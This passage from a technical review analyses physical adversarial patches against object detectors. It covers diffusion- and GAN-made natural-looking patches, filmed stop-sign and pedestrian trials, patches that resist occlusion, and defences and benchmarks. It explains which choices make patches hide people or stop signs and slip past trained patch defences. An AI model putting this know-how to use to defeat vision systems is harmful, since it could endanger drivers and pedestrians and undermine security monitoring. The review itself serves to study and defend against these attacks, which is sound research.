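In the second row, which serves as a control, an ordinary scrawl hardly affected the recognition of signs, but an ordinary apple or baseball lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 20 points. On the signs, the strong limit left accuracy about eight to nine points higher than the unconstrained methods did, a modest loss of attack strength for a patch that still looks like a scrawl. As Liu and colleagues relaxed the limit, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.9%, 7.8% and finally 1.5%, so the first small changes to the scrawl caused most of the total drop. PS-GAN's placement may also have helped it, because the other two methods sometimes put their patches outside the sign.

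The trained generator makes a patch in about a tenth of a second, not counting its 250 epochs of training, while the older methods took more than a minute. To support its claim that the patches look natural, the paper offers example pictures, not ratings.

### Searching without the detector's gradients

Both methods need the attacked model's gradients while making the patch. *Patch of Invisibility* replaces them with an evolution strategy, which needs only the detector's outputs. The algorithm adds n random changes ε₁, …, εₙ, scaled by σ, to the current code and has the generator draw a patch from each of the new codes. It then tests every patch on the detector. In its usual form, an evolution strategy estimates the gradient as

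(1 / nσ) · Σᵢ L(z + σεᵢ) · εᵢ.

Suppose the detector's average "person" score is 0.80. If one random change lowers the score to 0.70 and another raises it to 0.85, the next step moves towards the first change and away from the second.

*A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (2023), a summary by the same research group, explains that this works because the latent code is relatively small. The same number of random changes gives a much better estimate of the best direction when there are 120 numbers to adjust than when there are 49,152 pixel values. The generator thus makes the patch look more natural and a black-box search practical. The search still takes many queries. Testing 50 candidates on eight photographs each, for instance, would take 400 queries per step.

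### Where the attack enters a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures and generates a new one from pure noise by denoising it step by step. *Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion, which denoises a compressed version of the picture and follows a text prompt. One prompt was "A high quality photo of a Pomeranian, clean background."

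They first let the model draw an ordinary dog, P. Every step of the attack then begins by mixing P with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · P + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise level t rises from 0 to 1,000. They used t = 500. The model then removes the noise in three large steps. In each one it predicts the noise, ε_θ, from the noisy picture and the prompt c, and estimates the clean picture as

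( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c) ) / √ᾱ_t.

It adds back a smaller amount of the predicted noise and repeats the procedure. The program then pastes the resulting patch, P′, which has been redrawn as a dog, onto people in the training photographs. The detector's loss depends on P only through P′, so to update P, the gradient must pass back from the detector through all three denoising steps. The weights of the detector and the diffusion model stay fixed.

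The noise level controls the trade-off much as τ does for a GAN. Below about t = 300, the redrawing adds too little variety, and the patches resemble those of Hu and colleagues. Above about 700, little of P survives the noise, so the gradient almost vanishes and the model draws attractive dogs regardless of the attack. Removing the prompt during the search made the patch look unnatural but hardly made it stronger. YOLOv4-tiny's mAP was 8.21 without the prompt and 8.45 with it.

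Guided diffusion usually steers an image during generation by adding a gradient at every denoising step. He Kun, She Jisi and colleagues (2024), in *基于引导扩散模型的自然对抗补丁生成方法* ("Generating natural adversarial patches with a guided diffusion model"), combine a pretrained diffusion model with a network that predicts how well a patch will attack. They report that their patches are more natural than those from earlier methods and still highly effective. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) makes a similar claim for patches found by searching a diffusion model's compressed space, and *AdvLogo* (2024) also uses a diffusion model to attack detectors.

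### What realism costs on the same detector

Hu and colleagues compared their patches with the unconstrained patch of Thys and colleagues on six detectors. They computed a new natural patch for each detector, but the unconstrained patch always came from YOLOv2, so on the other five detectors they were comparing a white-box attack with a transferred one. This matters where the gap looks small, as on YOLOv3-tiny, where mAP was 10.0 with the natural patch and 8.7 with the unconstrained one.

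A fairer comparison uses only patches computed on YOLOv2. The figures below combine results from Hu and colleagues with those from Lin and colleagues. All are for pedestrians in the INRIA dataset, with mAP on clean images set to 100.

| mAP, patches computed on YOLOv2 | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 75.5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 72.7 |
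| Unoptimized picture | 62.7 | 71.2 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| GAN patch | 12.1 | 43.5 | 50.6 | 24.9 | 52.5 |
| Diffusion patch | 11.6 | 35.9 | 60.3 | 29.9 | 52.0 |
| Unconstrained patch | 2.7 | 22.5 | 12.9 | 3.3 | 39.4 |

On YOLOv2, mAP was only nine points higher with the diffusion patch than with the unconstrained patch. The gap was much larger when the patches were transferred to the eight other detectors that Lin and colleagues tested. On those, mAP averaged 66.6 with the unoptimized picture, 44.9 with the diffusion patch and 22.0 with the unconstrained patch. Relative to the unoptimized picture, the diffusion patch lowered mAP about half as much as the unconstrained one.

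Lin and colleagues state that their diffusion patches attack better than the GAN patches of Hu and colleagues. Their results support this when each patch attacks the detector it was computed on, with an average mAP of 18.2 against 21.8 on six detectors. But the diffusion patch was slightly weaker in transfer from YOLOv4-tiny, the one case in which they compare the two methods on all nine detectors, with an average mAP of 38.4 against 37.0.

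A more recent measurement suggests that making a patch look natural weakens the attack more than earlier results indicated. For their 2025 benchmark of defences, Zheng and colleagues recomputed both kinds of dog patch as white-box attacks on 11 detectors. Without a defence, average precision for people was 73.5 with the GAN patch and 71.2 with the diffusion patch, against 33.9 with Thys and colleagues' method. On clean images it averaged 92.7. The natural patches therefore lowered average precision by about 20 points and the unconstrained patch by nearly 60. In this reproduction, the natural patches may have done little more than cover part of the person. The benchmark did not include a grey patch for comparison, and in the T-SEA experiments a grey patch alone lowered average precision by between 18 and 38 points on INRIA. The test images also included COCO photographs, so the figures are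 not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### What people said about the patches

In Hu and colleagues' first survey, 24 people saw three GAN patches and 12 unconstrained ones and voted for each patch that looked natural. In the second, another 24 people did the same with six GAN patches and six real pictures. Lin and colleagues asked 114 people to call each picture natural or unnatural. The scores show how many participants voted "natural". For Hu and colleagues' surveys, they are for the individual pictures shown in the paper.

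| Survey | Unconstrained | GAN patch | Diffusion patch | Real picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, first group of 24 | 8.3% and 50.0% | 66.7% and 75.0% | not shown | not shown |
| Hu and colleagues, second group of 24 | not shown | 62.5% | not shown | 100% |
| Lin and colleagues, 114 people | 2.6% | 14.0% | 69.3% | 99.99% |

Twelve of the 24 people (50%) found the unconstrained patch from Wu, Lim and colleagues' work on invisibility cloaks natural, compared with 16 for the weaker of the two GAN patches. In a group this small, that difference could easily be chance.

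The GAN patches' score fell from between 62% and 75% in earlier surveys to 14% in Lin and colleagues' survey. The surveys may have used different pictures, but the task also changed. Lin and colleagues first showed participants examples of patches they considered natural, then had them judge GAN patches alongside sharper diffusion pictures. People seem to have judged each patch against the others shown. A score of 69% therefore depends on the other pictures in the survey and could fall when better generators appear.

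The 99.99% score in the last row can't be right, because a single vote among 114 is worth 0.9%. The true figure was presumably 100%.

Lin and colleagues also showed 114 participants pairs of patches, one from each method and both computed on the same detector, and asked which looked more natural. On average, 80.8% chose the diffusion patch. The share ranged from 64.0% to 93.0% across six detectors, so it was clearly above half for each one. This is the strongest rating evidence for diffusion models, because a direct choice does not depend on how strictly each person defines "natural". The result still depends on which pictures the researchers selected, and they describe the participants only as having diverse backgrounds.

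### Looking natural and going unnoticed

These surveys asked people about pictures of patches rather than patches in scenes. A photograph of a Pomeranian looks natural on a T-shirt but very odd on a stop sign. *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (Luo, Bai and Zhao, 2021) makes the related criticism that people easily spot patches made without regard to the background. PS-GAN takes the scene into account because its discriminator receives the whole patched image, but this does not replace judgments from human observers.

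"Unnoticed" can also mean either that people don't see the patch or that they see it without becoming suspicious. Passers-by may well see a large dog on someone's shirt, but the disguise still works if the dog doesn't make them suspicious. On a road sign, merely seeing the patch might be enough for someone to report it. To measure either effect, researchers would have to show people whole scenes without telling them about patches, then ask what they saw and whether anything seemed wrong. Some scenes would need ordinary printed dogs for comparison, because people might find any large picture on a shirt remarkable. The naturalness scores can't replace such an experiment, because at best they show that a patch's texture would not reveal it as a patch.

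### Why defences miss natural-looking patches

A natural appearance can also help a patch get past automated defences. One such defence, Segment and Complete (SAC), uses a trained network to find patches and blank them out. When Lin and colleagues added SAC to YOLOv2, mAP rose from 2.7 to 24.5 with the unconstrained patch but stayed at 11.6 with the natural-looking diffusion patch, making the diffusion patch the stronger attack.

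Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in several defences. They argue that it comes from the data distribution, meaning that natural patches are unlike the patches that defences have learned to recognize. Earlier researchers, they say, blamed high frequencies, which are the fine detail and sharp edges in a picture. On that explanation, the detail in a natural patch resembles its surroundings, so a defence that looks for unusual detail finds nothing. One of the papers they cite for this explanation is *NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a detector built specifically for natural-looking patches.

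They argue against the older view on the grounds that natural and unconstrained patches have similar frequency histograms. This shows that the two kinds contain similar amounts of fine detail, but not that the detail has the same form. A natural patch's edges could still resemble the edges around it.

To support their own view, Zheng and colleagues compared attacks by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two collections of images are in the features of a trained network. Among patches computed on Faster R-CNN, the distances between three unconstrained attacks were 57 to 75, and the natural patches were 149 to 173 from those attacks. The pattern is less clear on YOLOv2, where the GAN patch was 90 and 97 from two of the unconstrained attacks, while the third, TC-EGA, was 163 and 142 from the same two. Zheng and colleagues report TC-EGA as an exception and note that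 its YOLOv2 patch gets past two of the defences. That supports their theory, since an unfamiliar patch was hard for defences to detect even though it did not look natural. But the benchmark has only one patch for each attack and detector, so these distances reflect differences between individual pictures more than differences between kinds of patch.

The measurements of how well each defence locates the patch are better evidence. They give the IoU, as a percentage, between the area a defence marks and the true patch.

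| Defence | T-SEA | Thys and colleagues | GAN patch | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2 | 20.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 22.4 | 17.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| NAPGuard | 77.2 | 65.2 | 10.6 | 35.0 |
| PAD | 23.9 | 21.4 | 25.5 | 18.6 |
| NutNet | 18.1 | 20.8 | 38.9 | 13.0 |

SAC, Adversarial YOLO and NAPGuard were trained on examples of patches, and all three were much worse at locating the natural ones. PAD needs no training on patches and looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings. NutNet learns to reconstruct clean images and marks whatever it reconstructs badly. Neither was consistently worse on natural patches. This agrees with the training-data explanation but narrows it, because natural patches are hard to find mainly for defences trained on other patches.

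Zheng and colleagues also point out that defences raised average precision only slightly under the natural attacks. This is partly because these attacks had lowered it only slightly. PAD added 13.4 points against the diffusion patch and 34.5 against Thys and colleagues' patch. Assuming a clean level of 92.7, it recovered about 60% of the loss in both cases. NAPGuard recovered about 69% of the loss from Thys and colleagues' patch but only 13% from the diffusion patch, although it was designed to counter natural-looking patches.

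The most direct test was to retrain three defences on the benchmark's more varied patches. NAPGuard's average precision under the diffusion attack rose from 71.4 to 85.7, about the same as under the unconstrained attacks. However, the training and test images appear to contain the same patches, so the retrained network may only have learned to recognize that particular picture of a Pomeranian. Zheng and colleagues kept two other attacks out of the training set, and these better show how much varied training patches help. On one of them, retraining raised average precision from 52.2 to 73.2 with NAPGuard and from 4.2 to 71.3 with SAC, but only from 18.3 to 22.4 with Adversarial YOLO. Both held-out attacks use unconstrained patterns, so it remains unknown how well a retrained defence would detect a natural-looking patch it had never seen.

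## Filmed trials of printed patches

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether a printed pattern could hide an object from a detector, which no one had yet reported doing. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues had put computed posters and stickers on stop signs, and two road-sign classifiers misread the signs in photographs and in video from a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the same photographs and videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017).

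### Are detectors harder to fool than classifiers?

Lu and colleagues argued that the earlier test had made the attack too easy. Its classifiers received 32-by-32-pixel images, cropped around the sign and resized. Close cropping removes most of the change in the sign's size as a car approaches, and much of its slant, so the pattern always reaches the classifier in nearly the same form. A detector must also locate the sign, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern may appear at many positions and scales within the box. Detectors can also use pixels outside the box, which the stickers do not change.

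They claimed only that nobody had shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. Their experiment supports this claim, but the patterns they tested had been optimized against classifiers, and such patterns usually transfer poorly to detectors. The experiment could not show whether a pattern optimized against the detector itself would fool it.

Within months, the team behind the original signs put new stickers on a real stop sign to attack object detectors. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) showed several photographs and a short video of it in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*. In the video, YOLOv2 detected the sign only when the camera was close. Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to design the stickers, also missed it in many frames. They agreed that detectors were harder to fool than classifiers, and they had to simulate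 more conditions. In their full 2018 paper, Eykholt and colleagues add that their first patterns failed when the sign moved from its original position in the image.

The 2017 note gives no success rates, and Lee and Kolter's 2019 webcam test gives no count of attempts. One clear demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it works, because viewers do not know how many recordings failed. They also need to see an ordinary sign filmed along the same path, in case the detector would have missed that too, and a plain sticker of the same size, in case any sticker would have worked. The same applies to demonstrations in news reports.

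### Stop signs that detectors missed

In the 2018 paper, Eykholt and colleagues measured results by counting video frames. They tested two attacks computed on YOLOv2: a poster that covered the whole sign, and a pair of rectangular stickers at the sign's top and bottom.

| Frames without a detected stop sign | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
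| YOLOv2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Indoors, the poster seems to have transferred to Faster R-CNN without any loss of effectiveness. However, YOLOv2 kept every box with a confidence score of at least 0.1, while the Faster R-CNN program had a default threshold of 0.8. If the researchers left that default in place, a sign detected with a score of 0.7 counted as hidden. The frame totals also differ between the detectors, although the paper describes the videos as the same.

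The stickers did especially badly when the camera was so close that part of the sign was out of frame. Once a sticker began to leave the view, YOLOv2 often detected the sign again. The poster didn't have this problem, probably because some of its pattern was always visible. In poor light, from far away or at sharp angles, the camera captured only the sign's shape, colour and lettering, and the attacks failed.

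The search placed the sign at random positions and angles, so these patterns are universal across scenes, but each is made for one object. A high success rate on stop signs is therefore weak evidence of how well a patch would hide pedestrians or cars, which vary far more in appearance.

### Distance, angle and background

Zhao and colleagues filmed their stickers from farther away and from the side. Averaged over four angles, the stickers hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, but in only 70% at 10 to 15 metres. Averaged over distances from 5 to 25 metres, the rate was 60% from straight ahead and 83% at an angle of 60°.

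Ordinary signs that YOLOv3 would have missed anyway might explain this pattern, but the detection rates for an unaltered sign allow a correction:

corrected success = 1 − (detection rate, altered sign) / (detection rate, ordinary sign).

At 60°, this gives 1 − 0.17/0.91 = 81%, and from straight ahead 1 − 0.40/0.98 = 59%. The figure for 20 to 25 metres falls only from 89% to 87%. YOLOv3's failures to detect ordinary signs therefore explain very little of the pattern. It may still give lower confidence scores to the distant or slanted signs it detects, which would make those scores easier to push below the threshold.

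The surroundings affected the results. In another test, Zhao and colleagues compared digital images with video, indoor with outdoor backgrounds, and a sign on a pole with a sign alone.

| Hiding success | Digital, indoors | Filmed, indoors | Digital, outdoors | Filmed, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, no pole | 97% | 100% | 87% | 76.6% |
| YOLOv3, with pole | 89% | 92.4% | 73% | 53% |
| Faster R-CNN, no pole | 99% | 91.1% | 94% | 81% |
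| Faster R-CNN, with pole | 93% | 75.1% | 74% | 67% |

Against YOLOv3, the attack always worked on a sign without a pole indoors, but only about half the time on a sign with a pole outdoors. Printing and filming cannot explain the whole difference, because success also fell from 97% to 73% in the digital images. A pole and an outdoor background evidently make the detectors more likely to recognize a stop sign, which makes the attack harder. A laboratory trial with a bare sign therefore overstates how well the same stickers would work in the street.

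Zhao and colleagues used this finding to improve the attack. During the search, they placed the sign at plausible positions in photographs of real roads instead of on random backgrounds. This raised the success rate in filmed trials from 31% to 53% on YOLOv3 and from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN. Adding a loss term that rewards changes to the detector's internal features raised the YOLOv3 rate further, to 60%.

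### Patches on screens

A flat patch on a car disappears from view as the camera moves around the car. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached one screen to the back of a car and another to its left side, and switched the patches on them by hand as the camera moved. A real attacker would need a system to track the camera. The camera stayed four metres from the car, in an underground car park.

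With the best set of patches, YOLOv2 reported no car in 80% of frames filmed over a quarter circle, including frames where it labelled the car "bus" or "truck" instead. Another set, optimized to avoid all three labels, did so in 72% of frames.

The second screen clearly helped, raising success from 43% to 74% with the same loss and no switching. The benefit of switching is less certain. At the back of the car, using two patches in turn instead of one raised success from 62% to 81% with one loss but lowered it from 74% to 68% with another. On the side, it lowered the best result from 90% to 12%. Switching should have made the task easier, because each patch had to cover only half the range of angles, so such a large drop suggests that results varied greatly between searches or recordings. The final 80% came from combining the patches that had done best in earlier tests, so it may be partly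 luck.

Patches that minimized only objectness serve as a control, because they hid the car in 0% of frames filmed from the side. A lit screen alone therefore does not hide the car from that direction, and the 90% result must depend on the pattern.

In sunlight, the best success rate fell from 80% to 23.2%, which Hoory and colleagues attribute to the brighter surroundings and reflections on the screens. The patches were optimized on video of a single car, and they succeeded 71% of the time on a similar-looking car and 51% on a car of a different colour. Their success rate was at most 13.8% on YOLOv3, and the attack did not transfer to the two R-CNN detectors tested.

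### Where a printed patch loses strength

Printing changes a patch's colours before the camera records them. Many attackers add a printability term to the loss, but Zhao and colleagues instead limited colour saturation because they found that printers reproduce muted colours more faithfully. For patches on clothing, *UV-Attack* (2025) notes that simple transformations and rigid 3D models cannot easily reproduce folds in the fabric or changes of pose.

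A patch can also fail because a hand or bag covers part of it. In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that an ordinary search makes each part of a patch depend on all the others, so that minor damage disables the whole. They divide the patch into a grid of blocks and make a random share of them transparent at every step of the search, so the remaining blocks must work without them. During training, the grid grows from 2 by 2 to 6 by 6 blocks, the share of transparent blocks rises from 20% to 50% for each grid size, and the grid's borders shift at random.

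They tested this digitally on YOLOv2 with INRIA pedestrian images. The last three columns all include random changes of rotation, contrast, brightness and noise.

| AP for people | Unchanged patch | Random changes | 10% of patch masked | 30% of patch masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 96.2 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 95.5 |
| Thys and colleagues | 18.6 | 32.9 | 51.5 | 74.7 |
| T-SEA | 20.2 | 27.2 | 36.3 | 70.4 |
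| DePatch | 17.8 | 20.1 | 22.4 | 45.9 |

The three computed patches were almost equally strong when undamaged. Thys and colleagues' patch lost much of its effect when a tenth of the surface was masked, while DePatch lost very little. Testing only clean digital copies would not reveal this difference.

Thys and colleagues' method gave an AP of 54.8 and DePatch gave 29.0, averaged over random changes and three levels of masking. DePatch's AP was 35.2 without the border shifts, and 33.0 with random erasure but no gradual schedule. Cheng and colleagues had also changed the loss to account for how well each box fits the person. Without that change, AP was 36.9, so the block method is not responsible for the whole drop in AP.

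For the filmed trial, three people of different ages and heights wore printed posters on their chests.

| Attack success on YOLOv2 | 1.5 m | 3 m | 4.5 m | One hand over poster | Both hands over poster | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 12.0% | 59.3% | 0% | 2.1% | 0% | 25.0% |
| T-SEA | 25.0% | 46.3% | 0% | 75.0% | 29.2% | 13.0% |
| DePatch | 70.4% | 89.8% | 83.3% | 95.8% | 81.3% | 56.8% |

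Moving back from 3 to 4.5 metres shrinks a poster's area in the picture by more than half, and it cut the success rate of both older patches to 0%. This shows that wearing a poster on the chest does not by itself make YOLOv2 miss a person at that distance, so DePatch's 83.3% success rate must come from its pattern.

However, in some of these successes the detector still reported a person. Cheng and colleagues also counted a frame as a success if the detector drew a "person" box whose IoU with the real person was less than 0.5, and they acknowledge that their patch sometimes produces such misplaced boxes. These boxes would still trigger a security system that raises an alarm for any person in view.

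Many searches simulate distance by shrinking the patch, but a real camera also blurs it and adds noise, so the simulated and photographed versions differ more as the camera moves away. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (2026) adds simulated blur to the search. It also makes the patch self-similar, so that the attack works across scales and, ideally, when a nearby camera captures only part of the patch. This addresses the 2018 stickers' weakness at close range. The paper reports success in digital, simulated and physical tests under different lighting, motion and viewing angles.

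The camera's own processing is a further source of loss. An image signal processor turns the sensor's raw readings into a picture by adjusting colour, contrast and noise, and each manufacturer does this differently. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, included a neural network that imitates this processing in the search. In the notation used for other attacks, their method amounts to

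min over p, max over φ, of E [ L( C_φ( A(p, x, t) ) ) ],

where C_φ is the simulated camera with settings φ, and L is high when the detector finds the person. One part of the program improves the patch while another looks for camera settings that make it fail. Expectation over transformation would average over random settings, whereas here the patch has to cope with particularly unfavourable ones.

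Wei and colleagues report that their patch hid people from detectors when filmed with two cameras and four smartphones. They kept the scene constant, so differences between devices are easier to attribute to the camera than in trials at different times and places. They also compared the patch with T-SEA, but this is a weak baseline because, as Cheng and colleagues note, T-SEA's designers did not intend it for printing.

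### Why frames are not independent trials

In the DePatch trial, T-SEA succeeded in 75% of frames with a hand over the poster but in no more than 46.3% at any of the three distances with the poster uncovered. Covering part of a patch should not strengthen it, so small differences in pose, light or position probably caused much of the gap. Such differences can affect a whole recording, and the 108 images that the paper reports for each condition were 36 frames from each of three videos. Some of the reported rates, such as 95.8%, are not possible shares of 108, so the number of frames must have varied.

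Because neighbouring frames are so alike, the number of frames overstates the evidence. A standard approximation for the number of independent observations in a series of n frames is

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring frames. For the 236 frames of the indoor poster test, a correlation of 0.95 would leave about six independent observations. If all 236 frames were independent, the success rate of 85.6% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. With six observations, the margin is nearly 30 points. The correlation here is only an example, because the paper does not report it.

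In Zhao and colleagues' trials, successes clustered strongly in time. One kind of sticker hid the stop sign from YOLOv3 in 53% of outdoor frames, but in at least 93% of its best 100 consecutive frames. If each frame were an independent trial with a 53% chance of success, a run of 100 would rarely reach 70%.

Researchers need more recordings, with new printouts, places, days, cameras and people, rather than more frames per second. They should calculate the margin of error from the differences between recordings.

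### A thousand photographs by volunteers

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) came much closer to this design, although their patches create phantom objects instead of hiding real ones. They printed 60 patches, one round and one square for each combination of ten target classes and three detectors. Twenty volunteers each received three patches and photographed them in at least five public places, producing 1,011 photographs. The volunteers chose the distance, angle and lighting, and the patch was bent in about a quarter of the photographs.

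A patch succeeded if the detector reported an object at its location with a confidence above 30%. The table compares digital tests with the volunteers' photographs for patches computed on the same detector.

| Detector | Target class, digital | Target class, photographed | Any class, digital | Any class, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
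| RetinaNet (one-stage) | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

These rates are far below those from most filmed trials, even though the attacks were white-box. One likely reason is the volunteers' freedom, since nobody chose the conditions to suit the patch. The patches were also smaller in the photographs, usually covering about 2% of the image, compared with 5% to 25% in the digital tests. Braunegg and colleagues found that larger patches worked better, so the table overstates the loss from printing and photographing alone.

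Square patches often produced the label "kite" and round ones "doughnut", whatever their target, so an ordinary brightly coloured card of the same shape might sometimes produce those labels too. The target-class rates, the highest of which was 17%, are therefore better evidence than the rates for any class that the computed pattern still worked after printing.

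## Simulation, benchmarks and the measurement of success

A fair filmed test of a printed patch requires a second recording without the patch, and the two never match exactly. The sun moves, or the camera takes a slightly different path, and either can change a detector's output without any attack. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows comparisons in which the shadows and viewing angles differed between the objects compared. A simulator avoids this problem because it can render the same street with an ordinary car and then with an altered one, without changing the light, weather or camera.

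### Twenty-three attacks in a driving simulator

PADetBench uses CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine. For each attack, it renders 7,200 images, one for each combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, three places, five distances and 16 camera directions. It also renders the same scenes with clean objects and with objects covered in random noise. Lian and colleagues used the benchmark to test 23 published attacks on 48 detectors, in 8,256 evaluations. Most of the evaluations involve eight attacks on cars and twelve on people.

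Only some of the attacks are patches in the strict sense. The strongest attack on cars, ACTIVE, is a camouflage pattern for the vehicle's surface. Its success rate peaked above 70%, while some other car attacks never reached 20%. Most attacks on people are flat patches or clothing patterns, and most of these stayed below 20%. Some rates were negative, meaning that the detector found more people with the pattern than without it. The best attack on people was AdvTexture, a clothing pattern designed to work from several sides.

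Lian and colleagues think the car attacks did better because their designers took the object's three-dimensional shape into account. But a pattern covering a car also replaces far more of its normal appearance than a patch on someone's chest. The noise control suggests that this difference matters a great deal. The table shows recall and mAP for cars, in per cent.

| Detector | Recall, clean | Recall, noise | Recall, ACTIVE | mAP, clean | mAP, noise | mAP, ACTIVE |
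|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6 | 47.9 | 26.8 | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 |
| DETR | 74.6 | 32.8 | 23.2 | 63.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| DDQ (transformer) | 98.3 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 80.9 | 55.0 | 45.7 |
| EfficientNet | 97.7 | 97.4 | 91.2 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 50.6 |
| YOLOv5 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 88.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |

On Faster R-CNN, random noise lowered recall nearly two thirds as much as ACTIVE did. Five of the eight car attacks lowered this detector's recall less than the noise did. Three of the eight were designed for aerial images or for models that estimate distance, so their weakness is unsurprising. However, the benchmark calculates success relative to the clean object, so random noise has a success rate of 43%.

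Lian and colleagues rank the YOLO versions, EfficientNet, RTMDet and DDQ among the most robust detectors. They also find that high accuracy on clean images does not guarantee robustness. Transformers appear at both ends of the ranking, with DDQ near the top and DETR near the bottom.

The ranking mostly measures resistance to transferred attacks, because the benchmark reuses patterns from earlier papers instead of computing new ones for each detector. A modern detector may rank well and still be vulnerable to a white-box patch.

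Lian and colleagues also varied the weather, place, distance and camera angle separately, and concluded that these conditions can easily change an attack's success. In another test, they removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and distant positions, and several attacks on YOLOv7 became notably more effective. Since the detector was the same, the harsher conditions must explain part of the gap between PADetBench's results and the higher success rates in the original papers. The test removed these conditions together, so it does not show which one mattered most.

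REAP, a benchmark that Hingun and colleagues published in 2023, pastes patches onto road signs in real photographs and matches the geometry and lighting of each sign. The unaltered photograph serves as an exact control. Researchers are limited to the distances and weather in the photographs, whereas a simulator lets them choose both.

### White-box attacks on eleven detectors

The 2025 benchmark of defences by Zheng and colleagues tests each detector on patches computed on that same detector, which is the worst case for it. They used 13 attack methods to compute 94 patches on 11 detectors and pasted the patches into INRIA and COCO photographs, producing 94,000 images. The table shows average precision for people, without any defence.

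| Detector | AP under attack |
|---|---|
| DDETR (DETR family) | 4.6 |
| CenterNet | 14.7 |
| SSD | 16.6 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.7 |
| RetinaNet | 25.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | 28.9 |
| YOLOv4 | 40.0 |
| YOLOv5 | 46.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.4 |
| YOLOv7 | 65.1 |

The average is 30.7. Within the YOLO family, newer versions did better, but even YOLOv5 fell to 46, although the transferred car patterns in PADetBench had barely affected it. This comparison is only rough because the two benchmarks differ in objects and measures as well as in access to the detector. The ranking of the detectors is also uncertain. The dataset has only 94 patches for the 143 possible combinations of 13 methods and 11 detectors, so the averages may be based on different mixes of attacks.

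The benchmark's results show that a patch designed to transfer is not necessarily the strongest white-box attack. AP averaged 36.6 under T-SEA, which is designed to transfer, and 33.9 under the older method of Thys and colleagues. Under TC-EGA, which makes repeating textures for clothing, it averaged 44.4.

Zheng and colleagues also scored defences both on how accurately they located patches and on how often attacks still succeeded. NAPGuard located patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. A defence that marks the patch precisely may still leave the person undetected, so researchers need to measure whether the detector finds the person once the defence is applied.

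### How mAP can fall although nobody disappears

Measuring the detector's output directly still requires a definition of a missed person. Suppose a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.4 finds one person in each of four photographs, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The table compares four possible effects of a patch. Average precision counts every box, including those below the threshold. Object-level success is the share of people whom no accepted box (one that clears the threshold) overlaps with an IoU of at least 0.5. The last column counts only people whom no accepted box touches.

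| Effect of the patch | Average precision | Object-level success | No box touches the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a false "person" box with a score of 0.95 to each photograph | 0.37 | 0% | 0% |
| Shrinks each box to the top 40% of the person | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Removes the two lowest-scoring boxes | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Lowers all four scores below 0.1, in the same order | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

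In the first row, false boxes push the correct ones down to ranks five to eight, as in the earlier example with two photographs. Average precision is (1/5 + 2/6 + 3/7 + 4/8) / 4 = 0.37, lower than in the third row, where the detector actually misses two people. In the second row, every box has an IoU of 0.4 with its person and counts as an error, although the detector still reports a person in the right place.

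The last row has the opposite problem. Average precision stays perfect even though every person's score drops below the threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Mixing thresholds, as Lee and Kolter's 2019 summary does, makes the results more confusing.

Lian and colleagues prefer recall to mAP because an attack's purpose is to cause misses, and false boxes elsewhere do not affect recall. Using recall solves the problem in the first row of the example but not in the second, because a box that overlaps too little still counts as a miss.

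Recall can also hide a successful attack if it includes boxes with very low scores. Lian and colleagues describe the 0.5 in their measure as a confidence threshold, but it conventionally means the required overlap between predicted and true boxes. If they followed the convention, a car detected with a score of 0.02 could count as found. This would help to explain why ACTIVE lowered DDQ's recall by only about one point but its mAP by 35. DDQ's high rank for robustness may therefore depend heavily on the use of recall as the measure.

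### P3A and a stricter definition of success

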